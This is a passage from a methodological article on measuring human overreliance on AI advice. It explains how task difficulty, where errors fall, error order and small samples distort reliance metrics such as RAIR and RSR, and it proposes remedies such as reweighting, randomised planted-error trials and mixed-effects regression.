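Their method also requires recorded first answers, so it can't be used directly on a one-stage study. But it suggests that a model that infers first answers could be improved by using unaided answers to estimate how often people and the AI make the same mistakes, instead of assuming that they do so only by chance.

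## How AI accuracy, task difficulty and error placement change the rates

Two studies can report very different overreliance rates even if people use the advice in the same way. Suppose people answer yes-or-no questions and, when they initially disagree with wrong advice, switch to it 40% of the time. In the first study, the AI errs on questions that people get right 90% of the time on their own. They initially make the same mistake as the AI in 10% of these cases and switch to it in 40% of the other 90%, so they end up agreeing with 10% + 36% = 46% of the wrong advice. In the second study, the AI errs on questions that people get right only 20% of the time on their own. They initially make the same mistake in 80% of cases and switch to it in 40% of the other 20%, so they end up agreeing with 80% + 8% = 88% of the wrong advice.

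If people keep every answer that the AI confirms, the broad rate, which counts all agreement with wrong advice, is:

overreliance rate = 100% − (unaided accuracy on the items the AI gets wrong × RSR)

RSR is 60% in both studies, so the whole difference between 46% and 88% comes from the items.

Real AI systems often make mistakes on cases that people also get wrong. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, researchers either showed doctors an AI's suggested diagnoses during consultations or hid them. When a wrong suggestion was shown, the doctor's leading diagnosis matched it in 29 of 51 consultations (57%). When the wrong suggestion was hidden, the doctor's leading diagnosis still matched it in 19 of 47 (40%). The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.09), so many of the matches in the first group may not have been caused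 by the advice.

The overlap was much smaller in the third experiment in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, where people classified images made of dark and light cells. A simulated AI gave wrong advice only on images with 60% dark cells. People without the AI misclassified 4% of these images, and people who had the AI and no warning about its errors misclassified 35%. Nearly all of that 35% seems to come from the advice. Unaided people made more mistakes (13%) on the mirror-image items, which had 40% dark cells. If the AI had given wrong advice on those instead, and people had been just as easily swayed, the error rate would have been about 41%.

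This adjustment isn't possible for many studies because they report only how people performed when the AI was right and when it was wrong. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians were 62.5% accurate when the system suggested the right diagnosis and 40.0% accurate when it did not. The researchers call this gap characteristic of automation bias, but clinicians who ignored the system could show the same gap if it tends to fail on children who are hard to diagnose. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a scoping review, found 13 studies that split their results in this way, and wrong advice often went with worse performance. Where the right and wrong advice came with different cases, this pattern is weak evidence that the advice influenced people's decisions.

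### RAIR and RSR depend on the items too

RAIR and RSR leave out the mistakes that people already shared with the AI, but they can still change with the questions. Suppose someone relies on the AI when a question feels difficult, without considering whether its advice is good. They switch to the AI's answer in 20% of disagreements on easy questions and 70% on hard ones, whatever the advice says.

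If the AI is wrong only on easy questions, the cases where the person is wrong and the AI is right are all hard questions. The person switches to the AI's answer in 70% of them, so RAIR is 70%. The cases where the person is right and the AI is wrong are all easy questions, and the person keeps their answer in 80% of them, so RSR is 80%. If the AI is wrong only on hard questions, the same switching rates produce a RAIR of 20% and an RSR of 30%.

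| Where the AI is wrong | RAIR | RSR | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only on easy questions | 70% | 80% | 1.50 |
| Only on hard questions | 20% | 30% | 0.50 |
| On half of each | 62% | 62% | 1.24 |

Someone who switches at random, at the same rate on every question, has a sum of 1. By that standard, the first row looks like excellent discrimination, and the second looks like someone doing the opposite of what they should.

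The person in the first row does, in a sense, use the AI well, because they take its help on hard questions and it is good at those. But this success depends on the AI being weak where the person doesn't rely on it. An updated AI with different weaknesses could give this person the second row's results, and they would not know that anything had changed.

The last row assumes 100 easy questions, which the person gets right 90% of the time alone, and 100 hard ones, which they get right half the time. The AI's errors are unrelated to difficulty, yet the sum is 1.24, well above 1. The person makes most of their mistakes on hard questions, where they are willing to switch, so 25 of the 30 cases that count towards RAIR are hard. Most of their right answers are on easy questions, so 45 of the 70 cases that count towards RSR are easy. A person can therefore get this sum just by knowing which questions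 are hard.

### Two diagnostic AIs with the same accuracy

*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* compared two AIs that were equally accurate on the cases people saw but made different kinds of mistakes. The 46 participants, all living in the United Kingdom, read lists of symptoms and decided whether each fictitious patient had a cold, flu or dengue fever. In a two-stage design, everyone judged 60 patients with each AI, in random order. They believed that a company was testing two screening tools.

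The researchers trained one AI on equal numbers of patients with each disease. They trained the other AI on cases that were about 90% dengue, so it diagnosed dengue far too often. They then picked 30 right and 30 wrong diagnoses from each AI to show participants.

| | Balanced AI | Dengue-heavy AI |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on test cases | 82% | 73% |
| Accuracy on the cases shown | 50% | 50% |
| RAIR | 55% | 12% |
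| RSR | 58% | 75% |
| Sum | 1.13 | 0.87 |

Both differences between the AIs were statistically significant, and the difference in RAIR was very large. People resisted the biased AI's mistakes more often (RSR), but they also rejected nearly all of its good advice (RAIR), so the RSR alone could mislead a reader.

The researchers suggest that some people noticed the bias and stopped relying on the AI altogether. Another possible explanation is the instructions, which told participants that dengue was "very rare" and that Europe had reported only six locally acquired cases. The patients, however, came from an artificial data set in which the three diseases were equally common. Someone who believed the instructions would have good reason to reject a diagnosis of dengue, but that rejection would count as a mistake whenever the patient had the disease.

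The two AIs also diagnosed different patients, with more dengue cases in the dengue-heavy AI's set, so it is hard to say how much of the difference comes from the AIs themselves. Using the same patients for both would have ruled out the possibility that one set was harder to judge.

People still gave the biased advice some weight. In the published model, seeing the dengue-heavy AI's advice raised the odds of choosing dengue over a cold by roughly 58%, while seeing the balanced AI's advice lowered them by 21%. As the trials went on, people using the dengue-heavy AI also became more likely to answer "dengue" before they saw its advice, and people using the balanced AI became less likely to (p = 0.003 for the difference between the trends). The researchers added this analysis after registering their plan, and the different patients could account for some of the shift.

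### Is one-third the chance level?

The researchers sorted participants into four types by whether each of their rates was above or below one-third, which they call the chance level. With the balanced AI, 20 of the 46 participants were above one-third on both rates, a type the researchers call "collaborative". With the dengue-heavy AI, no participants were collaborative and 39 were "self-reliant", meaning they had a low RAIR and a high RSR.

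One-third is the right figure for someone who picks the final diagnosis at random. With three diseases, this person picks the AI's correct diagnosis a third of the time and returns to their own correct diagnosis a third of the time. Hardly anyone makes decisions this way. Someone who uses advice without insight is more likely to waver between their own answer and the AI's. If they toss a coin between the two, their RAIR and RSR are both 50%, well within the range for collaborators. Anyone who adopts the AI's answer at random between one-third and two-thirds of the time also counts as a collaborator.

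Like the coin-flip baseline, this line separates people mostly by how often they switch answers. Someone who never switches falls "below chance" on RAIR even though they did nothing random. The four types also add up to only 38 of the 46 people for the balanced AI. The sum of 1.13 is better evidence that people were somewhat selective in using the balanced AI's advice, but the easy and hard questions showed that people can reach such a sum without judging the advice.

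### When the AI makes more mistakes

The examples so far assume that people's habits stay fixed, but people also respond to how often an AI fails. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, had 577 people watch an AI try to draw ten diagrams from written instructions. The AI failed on one, three or five of the diagrams, depending on the group. Participants then bid for the chance to use the AI on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. Under the auction's rules, their best strategy was to bid what that chance was worth to them.

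| Failures seen | Average bid | Value if the success rate carried over |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 27 cents | 45 cents |
| 3 of 10 | 24 cents | 35 cents |
| 5 of 10 | 21 cents | 25 cents |

More failures led to lower bids, as expected. But the bids fell by only 6 cents, while the value in the last column, calculated simply from the reward, fell by 20. People who had seen the AI succeed almost every time bid much less than its record seemed to justify. They had to write the instructions for the new diagrams themselves and may have doubted their ability to do so. Cautious people also bid low on any gamble.

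If people follow an AI more as it improves, the overreliance rate can rise while the number of errors they accept falls. Suppose an AI is right 70% of the time and people accept half of its 30 errors per 100 cases, or 15. A better version is right 90% of the time, and people accept 80% of its 10 errors, or 8. The overreliance rate has risen from 50% to 80%, but the number of accepted errors has fallen by nearly half. A company that tracked only the rate would think the upgrade had made things worse.

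Dividing by all tasks instead of by the AI's errors creates a different problem. In *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System*, Biswas (2026) simulated 400 users who repeatedly choose whether to solve a task alone, accept the AI's answer or check it first, adjusting their trust as they go. Biswas defines overreliance as the average severity of the errors that users accept unchecked, counted over all tasks, with a partly wrong answer counting half. The table shows the users' results at the end of the simulation.

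| AI and task | Trust | Overreliance | RAIR | RSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good AI, easy tasks | 0.90 | 0.03 | 93% | 14% |
| Good AI, hard tasks | 0.83 | 0.12 | 99% | 5% |
| Poor AI, easy tasks | 0.72 | 0.07 | 84% | 29% |
| Poor AI, hard tasks | 0.50 | 0.28 | 87% | 26% |

The users in the last row trust the AI least but have the highest overreliance score. This makes sense only because the score rises with the number of AI errors that users could accept. Biswas points out that even a perfectly calibrated user can't avoid overreliance by this measure. If an AI is right 80% of the time, partly right 10% and wrong 10%, and accepting its answers is the best policy, the ideal user still has an overreliance score of 0.15.

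These numbers come from equations Biswas chose, not from observing people. The simulated users have a high RAIR and a low RSR, whereas Berger and colleagues found the reverse, on average, in real people. The simulation is useful for showing how a measure can change with the tasks, but not for predicting people's actual rates.

### Showing a good AI as right half the time

The hotel-review classifier used by Schemmer and colleagues was normally right 86% of the time, but their participants saw it get 8 of 16 reviews wrong. Experiments by Yan and by Kim and colleagues also made half of the advice wrong. More wrong advice gives each person more cases that could count towards RSR. At 86% accuracy, about two of the 16 recommendations would have been wrong, and since people got roughly half of the reviews right on their own, each person would have had about one such case. With eight wrong recommendations,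 they had about four.

The drawback is that overall accuracy no longer describes what would happen with the real AI. In the group that saw explanations, 56.3% of final answers were correct, compared with 53.9% of first answers and 50% of the AI's answers on those reviews. By these averages, the group meets the standard of outperforming both the person alone and the AI alone.

Even if people's reliance rates stay the same, how they compare with the AI depends on how often it is right. Suppose the group's RAIR stays at 38.9% and its RSR at 69.5%, and that first answers are equally accurate on reviews with right and wrong advice. People would then be right 72% of the time when the advice is right and 37% of the time when it is wrong. If the AI is right on half of the reviews, people would be right on about 55% overall, close to the real result. If the AI is right on 86%, its usual accuracy,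 people would be right on 67%, which puts them 19 points behind the AI instead of several points ahead.

A balanced sample also changes whether it is sensible to always follow the classifier. Someone who can't tell when it is wrong does best by always following it if it is right 86% of the time, but gains nothing by doing so if it is right half the time. Participants had no accuracy figure they could use to work out which case applied.

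Without feedback, people's main clue that an AI is doing unusually badly is how often it disagrees with them. If their mistakes are unrelated to the AI's, people who are right 54% of the time, like these participants, would disagree with an 86% accurate AI on about 47% of reviews and with a 50% accurate one on half. That difference is too small to notice over 16 reviews. An expert who is right 90% of the time would disagree with the first AI on 21% of reviews and with the second on half. A balanced sample may therefore have little effect on how novices behave and quite a large effect on experts, because the AI would seem broken to them.

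Some researchers compromise between making the AI seem mostly reliable and having it make enough mistakes to study. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, a study of chest X-rays, did this by showing each participant 18 right recommendations and 6 wrong ones.

### Harder tasks

When a task gets harder, both the person and the AI usually become less accurate, and how much people should rely on the AI depends on whose accuracy falls more. Ha, Monadjemi and Ottley (2024), in *Guided By AI*, gave people up to ten minutes to search a map of 2,000 social media posts for signs of an epidemic. An AI learned from the posts they flagged and suggested others. About 36% of the posts were about illness in the easy version, and about 9% in the hard version. People accepted more suggestions in the hard version, even though the suggestions were less accurate.

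Ha and colleagues conclude that people overrelied on the AI when the task was hard, but using a less accurate AI more isn't a mistake in itself. Its suggestions can be right less often and still be more useful if the task is harder to do without them. Suppose the suggestions were right 80% of the time in the easy version and 60% in the hard one. Suggested posts would then be about twice as likely to be relevant as randomly opened ones in the easy version, and nearly seven times as likely in the hard one. Random browsing is an imperfect comparison, since people could also search by keyword. To show overreliance, a study would have to find that people accepted more of the wrong suggestions than they should have, given how well they could do without the AI.

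Difficulty can also change the effect of a design feature. In the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, explanations reduced overreliance when the mazes were hard. A researcher who tested only easy mazes might have concluded that the explanations were useless.

Anthis and colleagues varied whether the AI failed on simple or complex diagrams. They expected failures on simple diagrams to put people off more, because they make an AI seem unpredictable. Language models sometimes fail at things people find simple, such as counting the letters in a word, while doing well at things people find hard. The average bids were 23 cents and 25 cents, a difference well within chance.

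Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may not mind an odd pattern of errors as long as it is easy to learn. Average bids can't show whether this is true, because someone who has learned that the AI fails on simple diagrams should bid less for those and more for complex ones, and the two changes could cancel out. For RAIR and RSR, this learning matters more than the average bid because it determines whether people change their answers on the right items.

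### Early and late errors

The order of the AI's errors can also change the rates. Suppose someone switches to the AI's answer in 60% of disagreements until they learn that it has made a mistake, and in 30% after that. They find out the right answer after every question. They disagree with the AI ten times, and it is right in five of those cases and wrong in the other five, with no errors elsewhere. On average, they switch in 60% of the cases where the AI is right if those cases come first, but in only 30% if the errors come first. They switch in 36% of the cases where the AI is wrong in either order, because they don't learn of the first error until after they have answered.

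| Order of the ten disagreements | RAIR | RSR | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| The five wrong recommendations come first | 30% | 64% | 0.94 |
| The five right recommendations come first | 60% | 64% | 1.24 |

In both orders, the person sees the first wrong recommendation while still trusting the AI and the other four after losing some of that trust, so RSR is the same. But if the errors come first, the person also sees the right recommendations after losing some trust, and is less likely to follow them. The person appears to discriminate better in the second row only because of the order of the recommendations.

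Nourani, King and Ragan (2020), in *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, tested whether the order of an AI's right and wrong answers affects trust. They showed 40 pictures of insects and similar animals to people who had studied entomology and to people who knew little about it. An AI had named each animal, correctly in 19 cases and wrongly in 21. Half of the participants saw all the right labels first, and the other half saw all the wrong ones first. After every five pictures, participants rated their trust in the AI from 1 to 7.

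Among the roughly 55 trained participants, average trust was much higher when the correct labels came first. Order made no significant difference to the novices, who greatly overestimated the AI's accuracy either way, presumably because they couldn't see most of its mistakes. One trained participant who saw the errors first noticed that the AI got better but by then "distrusted" its outputs.

Nourani and colleagues interpret this as the power of first impressions, but the average of eight ratings would differ by order even if first impressions had no special power. It would differ, for example, if people's trust simply tracked the AI's accuracy so far. When the right labels come first, that accuracy is 100% at the first three ratings and falls to 47.5% at the last, averaging about 80%. When the wrong labels come first, it is 0% at the first four ratings and then rises to the same 47.5%, averaging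 about 17%.

Measures taken at the end are a fairer test because everyone had seen the same 40 pictures by then. The trained participants' estimates of the AI's accuracy still depended on the order. On a longer trust questionnaire, the effect of order narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.055). First impressions probably lasted, but less strongly than the average ratings suggest. The participants only reviewed the AI's labels and made no decisions of their own, so the experiment provides no direct evidence about RAIR or RSR.

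Tolmeijer, Gadiraju and colleagues (2021), in *Second Chance for a First Impression?*, recorded what people chose. In three sessions over about a week, 201 people searched a list of 12 homes for the only one that met a client's requirements. They could ask an AI for a suggestion. The AI was either always right or always wrong within a session, and the researchers assigned each person to one of the eight possible orders of right and wrong sessions.

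The next table shows how often people who asked for help in the last session submitted the home the AI suggested. Each figure is an average over two tasks.

| First two sessions | Right advice in the third | Wrong advice in the third |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, wrong | 70% | 14% |
| Wrong, right | 63% | 6% |
| Right, wrong | 82% | 14% |
| Right, right | 87% | 11% |

People accepted correct advice more often if the first session had gone well, and the second session seems to have mattered very little. This pattern fits the idea that first impressions affect behaviour, though each percentage comes from fewer than 20 people per task. People seldom accepted wrong advice, however the earlier sessions had gone, probably because they could open the listing and check it against the client's requirements. Early experience may affect acceptance of wrong advice much more when people can't check it.

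The table also leaves out people who had stopped consulting the AI. In the group that always got wrong advice, the share who consulted it fell from 54% on the first task to 29% on the last. If the people who stopped were those who had lost the most trust, the rate for those who remain will understate how much trust the group has lost.

Tolmeijer and colleagues also report that people who received correct advice only in the first session trusted the AI more on average than people who received it only in the last. This comparison has the same weakness as the average in the insect study, because correct advice in the first session can raise all three of the averaged trust ratings, while correct advice in the last session can raise only one.

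Some experiments withhold the AI's errors at first so that participants will trust it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first ten suggestions were all right, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the right rating 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. These gaps are so large that differences in case difficulty are unlikely to explain all of them. No participants saw errors from the start, so the study can't show how much the flawless opening contributed.

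Researchers who aren't interested in timing can spread the errors out. The chest X-ray study divided its 24 cases into three blocks of eight, put two wrong recommendations in each block and shuffled the order for each participant. This prevents an unlucky run of early errors, but people will still tend to trust the AI a little differently after they catch its first mistake.

### Separating the people from the items

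The simplest remedy is to report unaided accuracy separately for the items the AI gets right and the items it gets wrong. The diagnostic copilot study and the experiment with dark and light cells both made this possible. Doctors in the first study agreed with wrong advice 57% of the time, compared with 35% for participants in the second, but they would also have given the AI's wrong answer more often without help (40% of cases, compared with 4%). By the formula for the lowest possible switch rate, the advice changed at least 28% of the answers it could have changed in the first study and at least 32% in the second. On this measure, the two groups look about equally easy to mislead, although the raw agreement rates make the doctors look much more gullible.

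Researchers can also calculate the rates separately for easy and hard items and then *reweight* them, which means averaging them as if every study had the same mix of easy and hard items. The table uses the earlier example of a person who switches in 20% of easy disagreements and 70% of hard ones, and who, without the AI, answers 90% of easy questions and 50% of hard ones correctly.

| | Easy items | Hard items | Equal mix |
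|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with wrong advice | 28% | 85% | 56.5% |
| RAIR | 20% | 70% | 45% |
| RSR | 80% | 30% | 55% |

This person agrees with 39% of an AI's wrong advice if 80% of its errors are on easy items, and with 74% if only 20% are. Reweighting both results to an equal mix of easy and hard items gives 56.5% in each case, as it should for the same person. After reweighting, RAIR and RSR add up to 1, which correctly shows that the person pays no attention to the quality of the advice.

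Reweighting works only if the AI is sometimes right and sometimes wrong at each level of difficulty. If it never errs on hard items, researchers can't measure how people respond to errors on those items. The levels should be based on how accurate people are without the AI, because a researcher's guess about what is hard may be wrong. Even then, items within a level will differ in difficulty. A hospital that wants to know how many AI errors will get past its own doctors should weight the rates by the mix of cases it sees instead of using an equal mix.

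A stronger remedy is to show the same item with right advice to some people and with wrong advice to others, chosen at random. Difficulty then can't explain a difference between the two groups, because they answered the same question. On a yes-or-no question, if people keep confirmed answers:

accuracy with right advice − accuracy with wrong advice = (share who start out wrong × switch rate for right advice) + (share who start out right × switch rate for wrong advice)

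Suppose 60% of people would be right on their own, and people switch to the AI's answer in 40% of disagreements. Right advice raises the share who end up right to 76% (60% + 16%), and wrong advice lowers it to 36% (60% − 24%). The 40-point gap equals the switch rate. If people switch at different rates for right and wrong advice, the gap is a weighted average of the two rates. Researchers can separate the two rates by adding a third group that sees no advice, which shows how many people would be right on their own.

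### A trial with planted errors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of this kind from the summer of 2025. The 44 participants were physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. Half received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

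| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| Leading diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

Both differences were highly significant, and the physicians who marked the answers did not know which group each came from. Because both groups diagnosed the same six cases, the trial is much better evidence that wrong advice affects doctors than a comparison of cases the AI happened to get right with those it got wrong.

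If the scores cover all six cases, the drop on the three altered ones was probably about twice these averages. It could be smaller if physicians who spotted an error also began to doubt the sound recommendations. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted the AI, so the effect may have been even larger on those who read the flawed advice.

The researchers conclude that the errors made the physicians perform worse by inducing automation bias. Physicians with flawed advice did do worse than physicians with sound advice, but the trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether, or by how much, they did worse than they would have done alone. In the example with the 40-point gap, 24 points are harm, from people who gave up a right answer, and the other 16 come from people who would have been wrong anyway and missed good advice.

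Planting errors also makes a study less realistic. In the chest X-ray study, the researchers created wrong recommendations by reversing the reference answer. A real AI's mistakes are distributed differently across cases. They may cluster on blurry images and unusual patients, where doctors struggle too, or on oddities that no doctor would miss. The AI's explanations may also fit its mistakes better or worse than any a researcher would invent. A trial with planted errors can show how people respond to those errors, but not how often they would miss a real product's errors.

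The copilot study used only errors the AI happened to make, which left about 50 consultations with wrong advice in each condition and an uncertain result. The AI also made its suggestions during the consultations. If seeing a suggestion changed what doctors asked next, it could have changed the AI's later suggestions too, so the consultations with wrong advice may not have been alike in the two conditions.

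Researchers could get some of the advantages of both designs by starting from mistakes a real AI has made. They would show one group the original mistake, another a corrected version, and a third no advice. The errors would be as plausible and as closely tied to difficult cases as they are in practice, and researchers would still assign participants to groups at random.

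## Calculating the rates from few decisions

When an AI is accurate, researchers have few chances to see how people respond to its mistakes, and RSR is calculated only from the mistakes on questions that the person first got right. In the invented data, that leaves 15 of the 100 decisions, and in most experiments each person makes far fewer than 100.

Suppose each participant makes ten yes-or-no decisions, the AI is right on eight, and participants alone are right 60% of the time, whether or not the AI is right. Participants then have an average of 3.2 cases that count towards RAIR (40% of 8) but only 1.2 that count towards RSR (60% of 2). The chance of starting out wrong on both of the AI's errors is 0.4 × 0.4, so 16% of participants have no case that counts towards RSR. Another 48% have exactly one, so their RSR can only be 0% or 100%.

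Even with four usable cases, a single decision moves a person's score by 25 points. If everyone kept right answers 60% of the time on average, about 13% of people would still score 100% and 18% would score 25% or less. These differences would be due to chance, so a researcher could not use them to tell independent thinkers from people who give in easily.

In the logic experiment by He and colleagues, each person could have at most two cases for RSR in each batch. Among people who underestimated themselves, RSR in the first batch averaged 67%, with a standard deviation of 44 percentage points. The standard deviation would have been 47 points if each of them had had exactly one case, so the individual scores are only slightly more informative than single decisions.

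*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* avoided this by showing each person 30 wrong diagnoses from each AI, partly to make the rates meaningful for individuals. With the balanced AI, the standard deviation of RSR was still 34 points. If people were right about half the time on their own, each had around 15 usable cases, and chance would account for a spread of only about 13 points. Most of the variation must therefore come from real differences between people.

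### Averaging people or pooling cases

Suppose one person kept a right answer in 1 of 1 usable cases and another in 2 of 8. Their scores are 100% and 25%, which average 63%. Pooling their cases gives 3 of 9, or 33%.

The average across participants measures how well a typical participant holds on to right answers, which is usually what a psychologist comparing two kinds of explanation wants to know. The pooled rate is the share of all cases in which someone kept a right answer, out of those where the person was right and the AI was wrong. A hospital counting the correct diagnoses it loses to bad advice needs the pooled rate, provided its doctors resemble the participants.

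Casolin and colleagues, who average people's rates, give another example of how pooling can mislead. Two people each start out wrong on one question where the AI is right. One ignores the advice and the other takes it, so the pooled RAIR is 50%. If the second person starts out wrong on another such question and again takes the advice, the pooled RAIR rises to 67%, although the two people's own rates are still 0% and 100%.

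They conclude that people who are less accurate to begin with raise the pooled RAIR. This is true only if those people also switch more often than others. If they switch less often, they lower it.

Averaging people's rates has a drawback too, because a person with one case counts as much as a person with eight. When many people have only one or two cases, the average is noisier than it needs to be.

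### People with no usable cases

A person with no usable cases has a score of 0 ÷ 0, which is undefined. Casolin and colleagues say this happens when someone's first answers match the AI's on every question. It also happens when someone often disagrees with the AI but is never right when the AI is wrong.

Their own experiment had 12 questions, and the AI was right on seven. A participant with 60% unaided accuracy would have had about a 3% chance of having no case for RAIR, compared with 48% for one with 90% unaided accuracy. RAIR therefore tends to be missing for people who are good at the task, and RSR for people who are bad at it.

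The next table returns to the ten-decision example, in which 16% of people have no RSR. Everyone's true RSR is 60%.

| What the researcher does with undefined scores | Average RSR |
|---|---|
| Drops those people | 60% |
| Sets their score to 0% | 50% |
| Sets their score to 50% | 58% |
| Sets their score to 100% | 66% |

Setting an undefined score to 0% treats people as if they had abandoned right answers they never had. It can also create a false difference between two groups, because the group that is worse at the task will have more undefined scores. The 50% that Casolin and colleagues used introduces less error here only because the true rate happens to be near 50%.

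Dropping participants works in this example because everyone has the same RSR. Suppose instead that half of the participants are right 80% of the time on their own and have an RSR of 70%, while the other half are right 40% of the time and have an RSR of 50%. Dropping participants whose RSR is undefined removes 4% of the first half and 36% of the second, which raises the average RSR from 60% to 62%. The bias is small here, but it would grow if the two halves differed more.

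Having few decisions is a bigger problem when one rate is divided by another. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), a two-stage experiment on advice from language models, divides the rate at which people follow right advice by the rate at which they follow wrong advice, counting only cases where they initially disagreed with the advice. In the invented data, this ratio is 60% ÷ 40%, or 1.5. The ratio is undefined for a person who never follows wrong advice, which is the ideal, because the denominator is zero. Among people who switch to wrong advice 40% of the time, about 13% would, by chance, never switch in four opportunities.

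### Modelling single decisions

Researchers can avoid individual scores altogether by analysing each decision separately. A *logistic regression* estimates how the odds of switching, meaning the chance of switching divided by the chance of not switching, depend on other things. For initial disagreements on yes-or-no questions, a simple version is:

log(odds of switching) = *a* + *b* × (AI right) + person effect + item effect

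"AI right" is 1 if the advice is right and 0 if it is wrong. The person effect allows some people to switch more than others, and the item effect allows some questions to produce more switching than others. In the invented data, the odds of switching are 15 to 10 for right advice and 6 to 9 for wrong advice. The first odds are 2.25 times the second, so without the person and item effects, *b* is log(2.25), or 0.81. If people switched equally often after right and wrong advice, *b* would be 0.

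This analysis can include people with no usable case for RSR. Their responses to right advice still count, and the researcher doesn't have to invent a score for their responses to wrong advice. The person effect also pulls extreme results from people with few decisions towards the average. But the model can't show what people would have done in cases they never faced, so its estimates can still be biased if they would have behaved differently from the people who did face them.

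To test whether an explanation helps people discriminate, a researcher adds two terms:

*c* × (explanation shown) + *d* × (AI right) × (explanation shown)

Here *c* is the effect of the explanation on switching to wrong advice, and *c* + *d* is its effect on switching to right advice. The *interaction term*, *d*, is the difference between those effects. Suppose people without an explanation switch to wrong advice 40% of the time and to right advice 60% of the time. If the explanation raises these rates to 50% and 69%, it multiplies the odds by 1.5 in both cases, so *d* is 0 and people have become more willing to switch whether the advice is right or wrong. If the rates instead become 40% and 75%, *d* is 0.69 and people have become more selective.

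The interaction term, like *d′*, can give a different result from the sum of RAIR and RSR. If switching rises from 5% to 10% for wrong advice and from 20% to about 35% for right advice, *d* is 0, even though the gap between the two switch rates grows from 15 points to about 25. Researchers should therefore report the rates as well as the regression.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* used this kind of test on 3,840 decisions about whether used cars were overpriced. Because the study had only one stage, it could model agreement with the AI but not switching. Some participants saw only the AI's overall verdict, while others also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and the technical details. The extra verdicts raised agreement with right advice from 69.8% to 74.7%, and with wrong advice from 58.1% to 64.2%. The interaction between seeing the extra verdicts and the AI being correct was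 close to zero (−0.02, p = 0.91), which suggests that the extra verdicts made the AI more persuasive without making its errors easier to spot.

That conclusion is less certain than the p-value may suggest. The AI was wrong in only a quarter of the trials, so the effect on agreement with wrong advice had a larger standard error (0.141) than the effect on agreement with right advice (0.086). The interaction is the difference between these two effects, and its standard error was 0.165. The data are compatible with an interaction from about −0.34 to 0.30, so the extra verdicts could have made people moderately better or worse at telling right advice from wrong.

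### Repeated decisions are not independent

An ordinary logistic regression, without person or item effects, treats every decision as independent. Suppose 20 people have 20 initial disagreements each, and half the people always switch while the other half never do. The switch rate is 50%. Treating the 400 decisions as independent gives a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, but the correct figure is about 11 points, because each person's decisions are all the same and the data amount to only 20 independent observations.

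Answers to the same question also resemble one another. In the used-car experiment, the model of whether final decisions were correct showed that cars differed greatly in difficulty. If people judged a typical car correctly 65% of the time, they would judge a car one standard deviation easier correctly 82% of the time and a car one standard deviation harder correctly 42% of the time. People differed very little in accuracy. They could still have differed in how readily they followed the AI, because someone who follows it more is correct more often when it is right and less often when it is wrong.

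Several studies include both kinds of effect for this reason. *Confirmation bias* (2025), which compares people's answers before and after they learn a language model's answer, planned them as part of a secondary analysis. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) includes effects for the clinician and the patient case.

These effects make the uncertainty estimates more realistic, but they can't make up for a narrow choice of items. All 274 participants in the experiment by Casolin and colleagues saw the same 12 birds, so every RSR describes responses to the same five AI errors. Doubling the number of participants would provide little evidence about how people would respond to other errors. Item effects also can't separate the AI's correctness from the question's difficulty if the advice for each question is always right or always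 wrong.

### How many people and how many cases

The 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed had an average of 309 participants. If each person in an experiment of that size made ten decisions under the conditions at the start of this section, only about 370 of the 3,090 decisions would count towards RSR.

He and colleagues calculated that they needed 244 people to detect a moderate effect. Such calculations usually measure effects in standard deviations, and a moderate difference between two groups of equal size is half a standard deviation. In their study, that is about 9 to 12 percentage points for the agreement rates but more than 20 for RSR, which was much noisier. A sample large enough to detect a given difference in agreement rates can therefore be too small to detect the same difference in RSR.

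The table shows roughly how many people a study needs in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference in average RSR. It assumes that people's true rates average 60% with a standard deviation of 30 points, similar to the spread in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, and it ignores differences between items.

| Usable cases per person | Standard deviation of measured RSR | People needed per group |
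|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49 points | 380 |
| 2 | 41 points | 260 |
| 4 | 36 points | 200 |
| 16 | 32 points | 160 |

The first few extra decisions from each person help a lot. After that, money is usually better spent on recruiting more people, because the remaining variation comes from real differences between people. A study meant to describe individuals needs many decisions from each person.

### The objection to conditional rates

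The switch rate, RAIR and RSR are *conditional* rates, which count only decisions that meet some condition. Campagner and colleagues therefore consider them harder to interpret and less precise than rates based on all decisions.

In the invented data, the rate calculated over all decisions does have the smaller standard error. If the decisions were independent, the RSR of 60% (9 of 15) would have a standard error of about 13 points. People kept a right answer against wrong advice in 9 of all 100 decisions, and that 9% would have a standard error of only about 3 points. But the 9% is less certain relative to its size, because its standard error is about a third of its value, compared with about a fifth for the RSR.

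The two numbers also measure different things. If the AI made half as many mistakes and people behaved as before, the 9% would fall to about 4.5%, but the RSR would stay at 60%. The RSR leaves out cases in which the person had no right answer to keep or no wrong advice to resist, so it describes how the person responds.

A wide interval therefore accurately reflects how few relevant decisions a study observed. Campagner and colleagues calculate their intervals by *bootstrapping*, drawing many random samples from the data and recalculating the measure each time. This method also works for conditional rates. If the same person makes several decisions, each sample should be drawn by selecting people and including all their decisions.

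### The counts to publish

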